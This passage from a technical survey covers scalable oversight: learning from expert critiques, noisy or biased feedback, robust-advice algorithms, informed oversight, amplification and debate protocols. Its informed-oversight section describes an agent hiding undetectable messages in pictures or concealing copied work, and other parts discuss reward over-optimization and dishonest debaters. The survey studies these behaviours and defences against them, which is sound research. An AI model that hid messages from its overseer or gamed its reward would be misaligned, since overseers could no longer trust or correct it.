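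This experiment compares the agent with another agent that learns from a reward model, so the factor of ten doesn't show how close it comes to an agent that gets a judgement on every response. In the online method, the agent writes 2,048 responses for every 64 choices, so the overseer sees one response in 16. The overseer's choices are noisy, but they follow the formula that the agent's reward model assumes, and real people's choices may not. People would also have to answer promptly, because training would pause more than 300 times to collect 20,000 choices in batches of 64. Bad responses did no harm in this experiment because nobody acted on them.

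### Learning from an expert's written criticism

A choice between two responses conveys at most one bit of information, whereas a written critique can also explain what is wrong. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tested how well such critiques work for training when an expert can judge any single output but not all of them. In one task, the small language model Qwen3-8B learned to write 1,000-word stories, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to plan the first experiment for research proposals in AI alignment, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. The reward model in each task started as a copy of the agent, so it was much weaker than the expert.

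Ye and Benton compare methods that use less expert feedback with an agent that gets the expert's score on every output, as semi-supervised reinforcement learning requires. Training on the order of 100,000 judgements raised that agent's average score by 39 points out of 100 for stories and 18 for research plans, and they report what share of this gain the other methods recover. They define success as a high score from the expert, so the expert is right by definition, although repeated scores for the same story typically varied by four or five points.

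| Task | How the reward model learned from the expert | Share of the gain recovered | Reduction in expert judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | Not at all | 8% | – |
| Stories | Advice or examples in its prompt | up to 35% | 50 times |
| Stories | Fine-tuning, small batches | about 80% | up to 20 times |
| Stories | Fine-tuning, large batches | 100% | 3 times |
| Research plans | Not at all | 39% | – |
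| Research plans | Advice or examples in its prompt | up to 35% | 30 times |
| Research plans | Fine-tuning | 100% | 10 times |

Even the reward models that learned nothing from the expert had the expert's grading instructions, and training on their scores improved the agents at first. Within a few hundred steps, however, the agents over-optimized for those scores, and the expert scored them lower. For these reward models, the researchers had the expert test the agent at regular intervals and reported the best results before the decline.

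Improving the reward model's prompt gave limited results. Ye and Benton tried grading rubrics based on the expert's critiques, as well as complete examples of its grading. For stories, rubrics recovered about a third of the gain with around 3,000 judgements, and most of that improvement came in the first round or two. For research plans, rubrics did no better than the original instructions. The expert used most of its judgements to compare possible prompts and check for over-optimization, so this method took more feedback to test the reward model than to teach it.

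Fine-tuning changes the reward model itself. The reward model first trains on the expert's critiques and scores of the original agent's work, then at fixed intervals on the expert's judgements of the current agent's work. For stories, the version that used the least feedback began with 3,000 judgements and added 1,500 every 500 steps, while the version that recovered the whole gain began with 20,000 and added 10,000 every 800 steps. The first batch has to be large because fine-tuning on only a few examples made the reward model agree less with the expert than before.

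To test whether the later judgements mattered, Ye and Benton took the reward models from successive rounds of the story task and used each to train a new agent from scratch. The first reward model, which had been trained only on the original agent's stories, didn't recover the whole gain, but the second and third did. All of them matched the expert's judgements about equally well on stories by an untrained agent, but the later ones matched better on stories written after several hundred training steps. The later reward models had also been trained on more judgements in total, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the benefit of fresh judgements from the benefit of additional ones. Still, if quantity were the whole explanation, the later models would probably have done better on the early stories too.

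Learning from the critiques also helped. When the reward model learned only to predict the expert's numerical scores, the agent over-optimized within 200 steps of every update, even when the reward model had as many judgements as the version that recovered the whole gain. With the smaller batches, a reward model that learned only from the critiques did as well as one that learned from both critiques and scores. Critiques make it easier to learn the reasons for a score. A reward model that learns only from scores may pick up on features that correlate with good stories, such as a certain length, which the agent can produce without writing well.

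Ye and Benton also looked for a way to predict whether a reward model would hold up, which could save judgements. For a small training step, the expected change in the expert's score is approximately

η × average of (expert's score × reward model's advantage)

where η is the size of the step. The advantage is how far the reward model scores an output above the average for the same prompt. If outputs that the reward model favours also tend to get higher scores from the expert, this average is positive, and training should help. In practice the expert's score sometimes fell anyway. An agent could suddenly start producing incoherent or overlong text, and a formula based on small, gradual changes missed this. Measuring the agreement accurately also took about 1,000 judgements, a third of the entire budget for rubrics.

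Choosing informative outputs for the expert to judge had helped in Kong and Yang's simulations, but neither method that Ye and Benton tried produced a better reward model than random selection. One method chose outputs on which the reward model's repeated scores varied most, and the other chose outputs on which its judgements differed most from the expert's. They tested these methods only for rubrics and examples in prompts, which can use about five or ten critiques at a time. Two prompts based on the same critiques differed more than the selection methods did on average, so a modest benefit would have been hard to detect.

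*DUO* (Feng et al., 2025) reports better results on simulated robots than earlier methods with the same number of queries. Its method selects queries that concern the agent's current behaviour, have uncertain answers, and differ from one another. The last condition matters when the overseer answers in batches, because the most uncertain queries may all be about the same thing.

Ye and Benton tested only two tasks and ran each method once or twice, so the exact percentages could easily change. Even when feedback on the story task is cut to a twentieth of the full amount, it still comes to about 7,500 critiques. If each took 20 minutes, one human expert would need 2,500 hours, or more than a year of full-time work.

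## When the overseer's feedback is wrong

An agent can compensate for random errors, such as a tired content moderator sometimes clicking the wrong button, by collecting more rulings. But if a moderator consistently mistakes a regional dialect for abuse, more rulings on posts in that dialect only make the agent more confident that the dialect is abusive.

### Random and systematic error

Suppose every ruling is wrong with probability p, regardless of the post and of the other rulings, and p is below one half. If a rule misjudges a share e of the posts, the rulings will contradict it on a share

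p + (1 − 2p) × e

If each ruling has a probability p = 0.2 of being wrong, a rule with a true error rate of 30% appears to be wrong 38% of the time, and one with a true error rate of 20% appears to be wrong 32% of the time. The better rule still looks better, but the gap shrinks from 10 percentage points to 6. Since chance fluctuations in a sample of n rulings shrink in proportion to 1/√n, the agent needs 1/0.6², or about 2.8, times as many rulings to detect the smaller gap as reliably. In general, random error multiplies the number of rulings needed by 1/(1 − 2p)².

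The same factor applies to the guarantee for reviewing posts at random, because regret measured by the faulty rulings is 1 − 2p times the true regret. The last column below shows how many reviews this guarantee requires for 100 rules and an average regret of 0.05 against the best single rule.

| Share of rulings that are wrong | Factor | Reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 3,700 |
| 10% | 1.6 | 5,800 |
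| 20% | 2.8 | 10,200 |
| 30% | 6.3 | 23,000 |
| 40% | 25 | 92,000 |
| 45% | 100 | 368,000 |

Kong and Yang's query bound depends on the overseer's error rate in the same way.

No such factor exists for the dialect. Suppose 5% of posts are in the dialect, and the reviewers call all of them abusive though all are harmless. An agent that learns perfectly from the reviewers' rulings will make 50,000 errors on a million posts, yet its regret will be zero by the reviewers' standard. If the agent uses the rulings to estimate the share of harmful posts, the random part of its error falls from about 2.5 percentage points after 400 rulings to 0.25 after 40,000, but the five points caused by the reviewers' mistakes remain however many rulings it gets.

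Errors can be unpredictable on each post and still add up to a bias. Suppose 55% of posts are harmful, and the reviewers miss one harmful post in five at random but never flag a harmless one. They will flag only 44% of posts. An agent choosing between "flag everything" and "leave everything up" will pick the wrong rule, and more rulings make this more certain. If the agent knows the miss rate, it can divide 44% by 0.8 to recover the true figure, but somebody has to check some of the reviewers' work to find that rate.

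Overseers can also be consistently wrong about what the agent can do. An overseer comparing two plans for a robot may prefer the one with a jump, wrongly believing that the robot can land it. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) bounds the reward lost through such a belief, and the bound does not depend on the number of labels. If the overseer overrates the jump by 2 points on the Bradley–Terry scale, training multiplies the odds of jumping by e², or about 7.4. A robot that should jump 10% of the time then jumps 45% of the time. The loss also depends on how often the robot reaches the situation and how bad the jump is.

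### Correcting the labels

When errors are random and the agent knows how common they are, it can cancel their average effect. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, do this for DPO, which trains a language model directly on comparisons. They replace the usual loss for each pair of answers with

((1 − p) × L(as ranked) − p × L(reversed)) / (1 − 2p)

where L(as ranked) is the ordinary loss for the labeller's ranking and L(reversed) is the loss for the opposite ranking. At p = 0.2, the ranking that the labeller gave gets a weight of 4/3 and the opposite ranking gets −1/3. Averaged over right and wrong labels, the result is exactly the loss that the correct label would have given. A simpler remedy, which weights the two rankings 80 to 20, leaves a bias.

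With n labels and a policy described by d parameters, the trained policy's shortfall from the best possible one is of order √(d/n)/(1 − 2p). Matching the guarantee for clean labels therefore takes 1/(1 − 2p)² times as many noisy labels, the same factor as before. The result assumes that p is known and that the answers in the dataset vary enough to cover the features that matter. In practice, the researchers tuned p by cross-validation. When they flipped labels in two datasets, performance fell sharply under ordinary training at high flip rates, and fell less with the corrected version.

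Real labellers find some comparisons harder than others, so the probability p of a flipped label varies between pairs. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) has the learning system estimate this probability for each pair from the pair's features. With the right probabilities and unlimited data, training on the flipped labels leads to the same policy as training on clean ones. However, the proof that the system quickly learns those probabilities assumes that it starts with an accurate reward model or policy.

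How often two labellers agree gives a rough estimate of p. If each errs independently, they agree with probability 1 − 2p(1 − p). *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) cites an agreement rate of 73% for judgements of responses to general instructions. That would correspond to an error rate of about 16%, and to 2.2 times as many labels as error-free judges would need. But the estimate misses errors that labellers share, as when two moderators both mistake the dialect for abuse, and extra labels cannot fix those errors. Some disagreement also reflects differences in taste rather than mistakes.

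A few trusted labels can reveal shared errors. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) considers how to use such labels with panels of language models that judge other models' work. It is usually better to calibrate every judge, correcting for its typical errors, than to find the most accurate judges and drop the rest. On yes-or-no questions, a judge that is wrong 90% of the time is as informative as one that is right 90% of the time, if the agent knows which is which.

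Training a reward model on a small set of human judgements may already work less well than using none. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) compares reward models trained on human labels with ones trained on labels that the language model generated itself. On average, the version without human labels beat the version trained on 512 human labels by 15.2% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and by 6% for Claude 4 Sonnet. With thousands of human labels, Sonnet, the stronger model, did better with human supervision. On two hard test sets, most of the reward models were close to random guessing, but Sonnet trained on 5,000 human labels was right 66% of the time.

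The experiment varied the number of labels but did not measure how many were wrong, so we can't tell how much of the deficit at 512 labels came from mistakes. If the error rate was the 16% estimated above, 512 labels carried about as much information as 236 correct ones. A model's own labels also contain errors, and there is little reason to expect them to cancel out, since they all come from the same model.

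### Consistency and robustness

None of these corrections help an agent that gets a single forecast for a single decision, because it can't average over many forecasts and it learns whether the forecaster was right only after acting. Researchers therefore look for algorithms with guarantees on both consistency and robustness, two competitive ratios measured against the offline optimum. Consistency is the ratio when the forecast is exactly right, and robustness is the worst ratio when the forecast may be wrong by any amount.

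The standard example is ski rental, which is what researchers call the platform's earlier choice between renting and buying a translation tool. Suppose the tool now costs 1 a day to rent or 100 to buy. Without a forecast, the best deterministic policy is to rent for 99 days and buy on day 100, for a ratio of 1.99.

An agent that trusts the forecast completely buys on the first day if the forecast is 100 days or more, and otherwise rents for as long as the need lasts. Its consistency is 1. But if the forecast is 30 days and the need lasts 10,000, it pays 10,000 instead of 100, and the ratio grows without limit as the need lasts longer.

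Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina (2024), in *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions*, a paper first presented in 2018, fix this with a small change. They choose a number λ between 0 and 1. If the forecast is at least as long as the purchase price, the agent buys at the start of day λ × 100. If the forecast is shorter, it still buys eventually, at the start of day 100/λ. With λ = 0.5, those are days 50 and 200:

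| Forecast | Actual need | Agent pays | Least possible | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days or more | 100 days or more | 149 | 100 | 1.49 |
| 100 days or more | 50 days | 149 | 50 | 2.98 |
| Under 100 days | Under 100 days | the daily rent | the daily rent | 1 |
| Under 100 days | 200 days or more | 299 | 100 | 2.99 |

In general, the ratio is at most 1 + λ if the forecast is right and at most 1 + 1/λ whatever happens. Here λ = 0.5, so the limits are 1.5 and 3. A smaller λ means more trust in the forecast. Lowering λ to 0.1 reduces the first limit by 0.4, to 1.1, but raises the second by 8, to 11.

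Forecasts are often slightly wrong, and Kumar and colleagues cover that case as well. If the forecast is off by η days, the ratio is also at most

(1 + λ) + η / ((1 − λ) × lowest possible cost)

For λ = 0.5 and a need of at least 100 days, an error of 20 days gives a limit of 1.9. The limit reaches 3 at an error of 75 days, and from there the general bound applies. The size of the error is a rough guide to the harm. For example, a forecast of 1,000 days for a need of 150 is off by 850 but still leads the agent to buy early, as it should.

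Choosing the purchase day at random improves both limits. The agent picks one of the first 50 days if the forecast is long and one of the first 200 if it is short, favouring later days in both cases. For λ = 0.5, the limits on the average cost become 1.27 and 2.61. *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms* (2020) sets out to prove that these trade-offs are the best possible.

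### More advice from a source that may lie

In *Online Computation with Untrusted Advice*, Angelopoulos, Dürr and colleagues (2019) ask whether a longer message would help. They again use the oracle's advice tape but let an adversary replace the message. Each algorithm then has two competitive ratios, one for correct advice and one for the worst possible advice.

For ski rental, one bit is enough. The bit indicates whether the need will last fewer than 100 days. If it indicates fewer than 100, the agent follows the ordinary policy of buying on day 100. Otherwise, the agent buys on some earlier day k. With k = 50, the worst-case ratio is 1.49 when the bit is correct and 2.98 when it is wrong. No deterministic agent can improve on that pair, even with a message of unlimited length.

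To see why, suppose the need will last 150 days and the advice is correct. To keep the ratio at 1.49, the agent can pay at most 149, so it has to buy by day 50. Now suppose the adversary sends the same message when the need will end on the day the agent buys. The agent acts as before and pays up to 49 days' rent plus the purchase price, when renting to the end would have cost at most 50. A more detailed message doesn't help, because the adversary can copy the detail too.

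This policy has slightly better extreme ratios than the rule of Kumar and colleagues, but it does worse when the forecast is slightly wrong. If the forecast is 99 days and the need lasts 100, an agent that buys on day 100 pays 199. An agent following their rule, which waits until day 200 to buy, pays 100, the least possible.

In bin packing, the problem of fitting items into as few containers as possible, an algorithm can do much better under wrong advice by doing slightly worse under right advice. With full trust in the advice, the algorithm of Angelopoulos and colleagues has a ratio of 1.5 when the advice is right and 6 when it is wrong. Accepting a ratio of 1.55 when the advice is right lowers the ratio under wrong advice to 5.1, and accepting 1.7 lowers it to 2.4.

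Randomness is more valuable when advice may be false. In the usual model, a bit of advice is at least as good as a coin flip, because the oracle can supply the best outcome of the flip. When advice can be false, an adversary can corrupt it but can't control the coin. For ski rental, Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the randomized rule above beats every deterministic algorithm on both ratios, however much advice the algorithm reads.

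All of this works because paying too much for a tool is a limited, recoverable loss. If following one false message could be fatal, a robustness of 3 would have no useful meaning.

### Hints that sometimes mislead

Over many rounds, an agent can also learn how far to trust its adviser. In *Online Learning with Imperfect Hints*, Bhaskara, Cutkosky and colleagues (2020) study the earlier problem of pushing something using hints about which direction will be bad. The agent gets a hint before each of T rounds, but B of the hints are bad, meaning that their match with the true cost vector is below the margin α. The agent doesn't know B, α or which hints are bad.

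The agent starts from the point that an ordinary learning algorithm outputs and moves away from the direction of the hint. It divides the length of this step by r, a measure of distrust that starts at 1. Whenever a hint turns out to have pointed the wrong way, r² grows by the size of the mismatch, which is at most 1. After 99 completely misleading hints, r is 10 and the agent moves a tenth as far as it would have at the start. The step also shrinks to nothing near the edge of the allowed region, so a hint can't push the agent outside it.

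Leaving out constants, the regret against the best fixed point is at most

((1 + √B)/α) × log(1 + T − B)

and never more than order √T, the rate without hints. Four times as many bad hints therefore roughly double the regret. The agent loses little by listening even to a useless adviser.

No agent can avoid the dependence on √B. In one example, the hint is always the same but is wrong at random in a share B/T of the rounds. The losses balance so that every action has an average loss of zero, but by luck some fixed action ends up well ahead. With 10,000 bad hints in a million rounds, the expected regret is at least 50, even though no adversary chooses the bad rounds.

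The hints can be both rare and unreliable. Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) show that an agent asking for about √T hints, at random times, has regret of order √B × log T, where B now counts every round whose hint would be bad, whether or not the agent asks for it. The random timing matters because the adversary must decide whether to spoil a round's hint without knowing whether the agent will ask for it. If the adversary could predict the requests, it could spoil every hint the agent receives.

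The explicit bound tolerates far fewer bad hints than the rate suggests. For α = 1/2 and a million rounds, the bound on regret is 1,200 with no bad hints and about 3,100 with 100. Above roughly 300 bad hints, or 0.03% of the rounds, it exceeds 4,500, which is the underlying method's guarantee without any hints.

Both algorithms can tolerate an unreliable adviser because they receive the true cost vector after every round and learn from it. On the moderation platform, the only outcome is another human ruling, so a biased reviewer could corrupt both the advice and the ruling used to check it.

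### Detecting a bias

Taylor, whose idea led to the two models of rare catastrophes, also suggested a way for an agent to find persistent biases in its own predictions. The agent keeps a list of n possible corrections, such as "raise every forecast a tenth of the way towards 1" or "lower every forecast by a fifth". A forecast here is the probability that a post is harmful, though the method also works for predictions made up of many numbers. In each round the agent does the following:

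1. It gives each correction a weight, as Hedge does with rules.
2. It finds a forecast that the weighted average of the corrections would leave unchanged, and issues that forecast.
3. It learns what the loss would have been under each correction, and moves weight towards those that would have helped.

If the two corrections above have equal weight, they cancel when the agent's forecast is 1/3. The first would raise it to 0.40 and the second would lower it to 0.27, and the average of those is 1/3. If harmful posts prove common and the first correction's weight grows to 90%, the forecast at which they cancel rises to 0.82. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, such a forecast always exists if each correction changes continuously with the forecast and the possible forecasts form a closed, bounded, convex set.

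The agent's forecast is the weighted average of the corrected forecasts, so if the loss is convex (as squared error is), the agent's loss is at most the weighted average of their losses. Hedge keeps that average close to the loss of the best correction. For 100 corrections, a million rounds and losses between 0 and 1, applying any one correction to every forecast the agent made would have lowered its total loss by at most about 1,500, the same bound as before. The benchmark is the agent's own record with one consistent bias removed, which could still be much worse than a good forecaster's record.

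The agent could expose a biased reviewer by using that reviewer's rulings to make its forecasts and a few expert rulings to measure the loss. One correction on the list might be "ignore the reviewer's flag if the post is in this dialect". If the dialect makes up 5% of posts and the reviewer is wrong about all of them, this correction lowers the average loss by up to 0.05. Combining the method with random reviewing limits any remaining gain to about that size after about 3,700 expert rulings, regardless of how many rulings the ordinary reviewer has supplied. A bias that affects only 0.5% of posts would need 100 times as many expert rulings.

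The overseer needs a large sample because it doesn't know where to look. A random sample of 3,700 posts contains about 185 in the dialect, and an expert who already suspected the problem could confirm it with about two dozen of those.

The expert rulings have to be right. If the biased reviewer's rulings also determined the loss, the correction that ignores the reviewer's flags would look like a mistake, and the agent would drive its weight towards zero. The list must also include a correction that matches the bias. A longer list requires few extra rulings, because their number grows with log n, but it can make the balancing forecast harder to compute. The agent can find a forecast of a single probability by repeated halving, but for predictions made up of many numbers, nobody knows an efficient method that works for all continuous corrections. Blum and Mansour published a very similar idea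 in 2007 and avoided this difficulty by allowing only linear corrections.

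## When the task is too hard for the overseer to judge directly

An overseer can be careful, unbiased and available in every round and still be unable to tell good work from bad. Suppose an agent has written two patches for a security hole in a program. The overseer reads the code and gives patch A a 90% chance of closing the hole and patch B a 70% chance. The agent has run hundreds of tests and knows the true figures are 20% for A and 95% for B. If a patch fails, nobody will notice until an attack, so the overseer never learns the outcome.

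Christiano's 2016 post "Adequate oversight" compares an agent trained on the overseer's expectation of how good each action is with an agent that maximizes its own, better-informed expectation. In this example, the first agent submits patch A and closes the hole one time in five, while the second submits patch B and nearly always succeeds. Over 1,000 such choices, the first agent leaves 750 more holes open. More feedback doesn't help, because the overseer would favour patch A every time.

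Perhaps nine in ten patches that look like A do work, and the overseer has no way of knowing that this one probably doesn't. The overseer therefore isn't making the kind of systematic error discussed in the previous section.

### Informed oversight

The two agents would choose the same patch if the overseer had the test results. The informed oversight problem is how to give the overseer whatever the agent knows about its own actions. Taylor's 2016 Arbital article *Informed oversight* explains that this can be difficult even if the overseer is smarter than the agent, because the agent may have had thoughts while choosing its action that the overseer never had.

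In one of its examples, the agent fills in part of a Sudoku puzzle that has many solutions, and its work is good if the entries belong to one of those solutions. The overseer can also solve the puzzle but will probably find a different solution, which doesn't show whether the agent's entries are right. This is easy to fix, because the agent can show its complete solution.

In another example, the agent has to draw pictures of cats without hiding messages in them. If the overseer can't detect the messages, it has to score pictures with and without them the same way, so the agent has no reason to leave them out. Asking the agent for a justification doesn't help, because it can prove that a picture contains a message by revealing it, but there is no short proof that a picture contains none. The overseer could look at the agent's thought processes instead, but would then have to understand how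 the agent works inside.

Saunders, in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, proposes making up for rare detection with large penalties. Suppose reading a hidden message takes a 20-bit key, and the overseer tries one key at random on each picture. The overseer will catch about one message in a million. If hiding a message is worth 1 to the agent, a penalty of slightly more than a million gives hiding one a negative expected value. However, an agent that learned only from penalties it had received would have to hide about a million messages, on average, before its first penalty. Saunders therefore assumes that the agent correctly understands the new reward scheme from the start. The overseer also has to know how likely detection is.

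Another option is to reward the agent for informative explanations. Saunders points out in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* that this can fail when a good explanation would lower the overseer's opinion of the action. An agent that copied a story from an obscure book would lose more reward by admitting it than it would gain for being informative.

### Amplification

The overseer can also get help with each judgement. In Christiano's iterated amplification, a person who has to decide whether a patch is safe breaks the question into easier ones, such as whether the patch handles empty inputs correctly, and then combines the answers. If those questions are still too hard, other people can break them down in the same way.

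Without AI assistance, a single judgement takes 1,111,111 human answers if each person asks ten sub-questions and the questions become easy enough to answer directly after six levels. At two minutes per answer, that is about 18 years of full-time work.

Training avoids most of this work. An AI system first learns to answer the easiest questions as a person would. With ten answers from the system, a person can then answer slightly harder questions, and the system learns to imitate those answers. Each training example takes one session with a person and ten calls to the system. If each level of difficulty needed 5,000 examples, seven levels would take 35,000 sessions, and the trained system could then answer any number of similar questions.

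Errors can build up from level to level. Suppose each answer depends on ten sub-answers, and one wrong sub-answer spoils it. If the system gets 1% of the easiest questions wrong, and errors are independent, then 9.6% of answers are wrong one level up and 63% are wrong two levels up. Amplification therefore needs a way to break down questions so that some sub-answers can be wrong without spoiling the answer, or a way to find the wrong ones.

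### Judging one disputed step

Debate looks for wrong answers by having a second AI system argue against the first. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018. Instead of going through the whole tree of subquestions, the debaters follow one branch down to a question that a person can answer. In the original theory, the honest debater sometimes needed an astronomical amount of computation to win. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest debater needs little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power.

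One of their examples is a review of the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The instructions are to find the relevant studies, leave out any with clear methodological flaws, and analyse the rest. Whether a flaw is clear is a matter of human judgement. Say there are 1,000 studies. In the simplest protocol, the debate goes as follows:

1. Debater A carries out the whole review and writes down every step, including its verdict on each study and the reasons for it.
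2. Debater B goes through the record and names one step that it says is wrong.
3. A human judge looks only at that step and at the earlier results it depends on. If the step is right, A wins. If not, B wins.

B can name a wrong step only if A made one. If A's conclusion is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, and B can find it by doing the review itself. The theorem covers any task that a person could settle by checking T written steps. The debaters' work is of order T log T, but the number of human judgements stays constant, and in this protocol it is at most one.

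The benchmark is the verdict a person would reach after checking every step. The theorem assumes that the judge always gives the same answer to the same question, that this answer is correct by definition, and that both debaters can predict it accurately. An error does no lasting harm if the debate ends before anyone acts on the answer.

Debate reduces the human's work in judging each debate, but it doesn't reduce the number of debates. A training run of 100,000 debates could still need 100,000 human judgements, unless a reward model makes some of them. After training, the debaters continue to check each other without a human judge, and the user trusts one debater's answer unless the other objects.

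### When judges disagree

Real judges often disagree about whether a study is flawed. To handle this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues have debater A state the probability that a human would say "flawed", for example 75%. The debaters then draw the verdict at random with that probability. Each picks a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's, and they add the two and drop any whole part. The verdict is "flawed" if the result is below 0.75. If A picks 0.6 and B picks 0.3, the result is 0.9, so the review continues as if the judge had said "not flawed". Neither debater can influence the result as long as the other picks at random. If B thinks the 75% is wrong, it stops the debate, and human raters answer that one question many times. A wins if the share of "flawed" answers is close enough to 75%.

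A dishonest debater could still misstate every probability by an amount too small for the raters to detect, and over thousands of steps these errors might change the conclusion. The theorem therefore has a stability condition, which requires that the probability of the final verdict change by less than K × s if no human answer's probability changes by more than s. The number of human judgements is then of order K², regardless of the number of steps.

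K can be small or very large. Suppose raters would approve each of the 1,000 studies with probability 90%. If the final verdict requires only a majority of the studies to pass, K is about 2.3, because the raters would have to change their minds a great deal to change the verdict. If the verdict requires all 1,000 studies to pass, K can be as high as 1,000, because lowering each study's chance of passing from 100% to 99.9% would lower the chance that they all pass to 37%.

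Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give the example of a legal contract in which one misplaced comma can lose millions. This is the least stable kind of task. The simple protocol can handle it with one judgement if every judge would give the same answer, but the protocol for judges who disagree may need an enormous number of judgements.

The number of judgements needed is large even when K is small. With the constants in the published protocol, the raters have to estimate the disputed probability to within 1/(600K). For K = 1, this takes about 20 million judgements, or more than 160 years of full-time work at one minute each. Finding the majority verdict on 1,000 studies takes about 105 million judgements, although asking about every study once would take only 1,000. The protocol saves human effort only on tasks with tens of millions of steps or more.

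The protocol is also guaranteed to reach the right verdict only 60% of the time. Holding about 130 separate debates and taking the majority verdict could raise this to 99%. A better proof might reduce all these numbers. By the usual polling formula, estimating a probability to within five percentage points takes only about 400 ratings, but with that tolerance the existing proof covers only verdicts that hardly depend on the human answers.

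This protocol allows for only random disagreement among human raters. If most raters misunderstand a statistical method, the debaters learn the same mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can work when judges are consistently wrong about some questions.

### How much of a debate the judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count the bits a judge must read to decide a debate. They treat the task as a circuit of simple logical operations called gates, each of which turns two bits into one. Debater A writes down the output of every gate, and debater B gives the number of a gate where A went wrong. With a million gates, the judge reads 23 bits, of which 20 identify the gate and three are its output and two inputs. The judge then checks whether the output follows from the inputs.

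No protocol can do much better. If a judge reads b bits, choosing each one based on the bits already read, there are at most 2^b − 1 positions the judge could ever look at. With 19 bits, that is 524,287 positions. If the answer depends on all of a million input bits, the judge could never look at about half of them and would miss an error there. Letting the judge also make random choices reduces the number of bits the judge must read by at most about three.

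Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the requirement at around 20 bits for an input of a million bits, however complex the problem, though 20 is strictly the minimum. Their construction still needs only 43 bits if checking the answer takes as many gates as the square of the input length.

These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power, who write out records with millions or even trillions of entries. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) list as an open question whether debates between real language models need so little reading. A bit is also a poor measure of human effort, because checking a logical operation takes a second, while deciding whether a study has a serious flaw may take an expert all afternoon.

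### Flaws that neither debater can find

In all these protocols, the honest debater has to find the flaw in a dishonest argument. Beth Barnes and Christiano showed that this can be practically impossible, and called it the problem of obfuscated arguments.

A dishonest debater claims that a 600-digit number, which is the product of two large primes, is prime. The debater divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into 1,000 ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Of these claims, 999 are true and one is false. The opponent can quickly show with a standard test that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them. If the opponent has to name the false claim, they have a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing right. The dishonest debater doesn't know which claim is false either, but can still make the argument.

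The 2023 protocols avoid this by requiring an argument that a person could check in full, given enough time. Checking every possible factor of a 600-digit number would take far longer than the age of the universe, so the argument above doesn't qualify. But the requirement also excludes any true conclusion that an AI system can reach only by reasoning too long for people to check.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, try to relax it. The opponent no longer has to find the false claim and instead estimates how likely each claim is to be true:

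1. The prover splits the question into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives a probability for each claim.
3. The prover picks a claim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. The debate then continues with that claim.

In the example, the estimator can give every claim a probability of 99.9%. On average, one claim in 1,000 is then false, which is enough to reject the conclusion that the number is prime. To show that one of these probabilities is badly wrong, the prover would have to know which range contains the factor. The prover could argue that a true claim should have a probability of 100%, but that corrects the estimate by only a tenth of a percentage point.

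This defence can also defeat an honest prover. If the number is prime, all 1,000 claims are true, but the estimator can still give each of them 99.9%, and the prover can again object only to a tenth of a percentage point. The guarantee therefore has a stability condition: the honest prover needs an argument whose conclusion survives small changes in the probabilities of its parts. With such an argument, an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as its opponent. The 1,000 ranges fail this condition because one false claim overturns the conclusion. To show that a number is prime, the prover needs a more stable argument, and for some true conclusions there may not be one.

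### Spot checks without an opponent

Debate also depends on the debaters' incentives. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate requires two systems of equal ability, at least one of which tells the truth. They instead study a single AI system that has to convince the overseer.

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved that no efficient method for checking a system's answers without an opponent works for every task that relies on human judgement. Suppose the system reports 1,000,000 human judgements and whether the number of "yes" answers is even or odd. A single false judgement changes the result, and with no opponent to point it out, the overseer would have to check nearly all the judgements.

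Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the result is robust, so it stays the same if up to a fraction ε of the human answers are changed. The overseer then only has to make sure that no more than that fraction is false, and a random sample is enough for this. If more than 1% of the answers are false, 459 random checks will find at least one with 99% probability. The number of checks grows with 1/ε and doesn't depend on how many answers there are.

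The system also has to prove that it asked the right questions and combined the answers correctly. This part is pure computation, so cryptographic methods can verify it without human judgement. Verification is harder when later questions depend on earlier answers. For a chain of d stages, one version of the protocol needs about d times as many checks. Another version avoids the extra checks but is secure only against a system with limited computing power.

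A robust result can also tolerate an overseer who is sometimes wrong. Suppose all the questions are fixed in advance, the result stays correct when up to 1% of the answers are false, and the overseer is wrong about 0.4% of the questions. The overseer then has to check about 770 answers instead of 459, to ensure that the system disagrees with the overseer on at most 0.6%. Chen and colleagues suggest making results more robust by rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This removes random slips but not the errors that people share. Defining the right result also takes more human answers this way, though the overseer still checks only a sample.

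Without an opponent, the overseer must supply a few hundred judgements, whereas debate requires only one. This is still far fewer than the 20 million in the protocol for judges who disagree, but the conditions differ because Chen and colleagues assume that each question has one fixed answer.

### Judging parts instead of wholes

An overseer may be unable to judge a piece of work only because it is too long. Yan and Lipton (2024), in *A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, assume that people can give reliable feedback only on outputs below a certain length. Their example is an essay. Suppose it has ten arguments of 200 words each, and a reader can reliably judge at most 200 words at a time. The agent's high-level policy chooses which argument comes next, its low-level policies write the passages, and the reader scores each passage separately.

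Scoring passages separately could encourage the agent to write a brilliant passage that wanders off the subject and spoils the rest of the essay. To prevent this, the agent gets a large bonus for finishing the argument it set out to make. If each word can earn at most 1 point and the whole essay at most 2,000, a bonus of at least 4,000 ensures that the agent can't gain enough by digressing to make up for losing the bonus.

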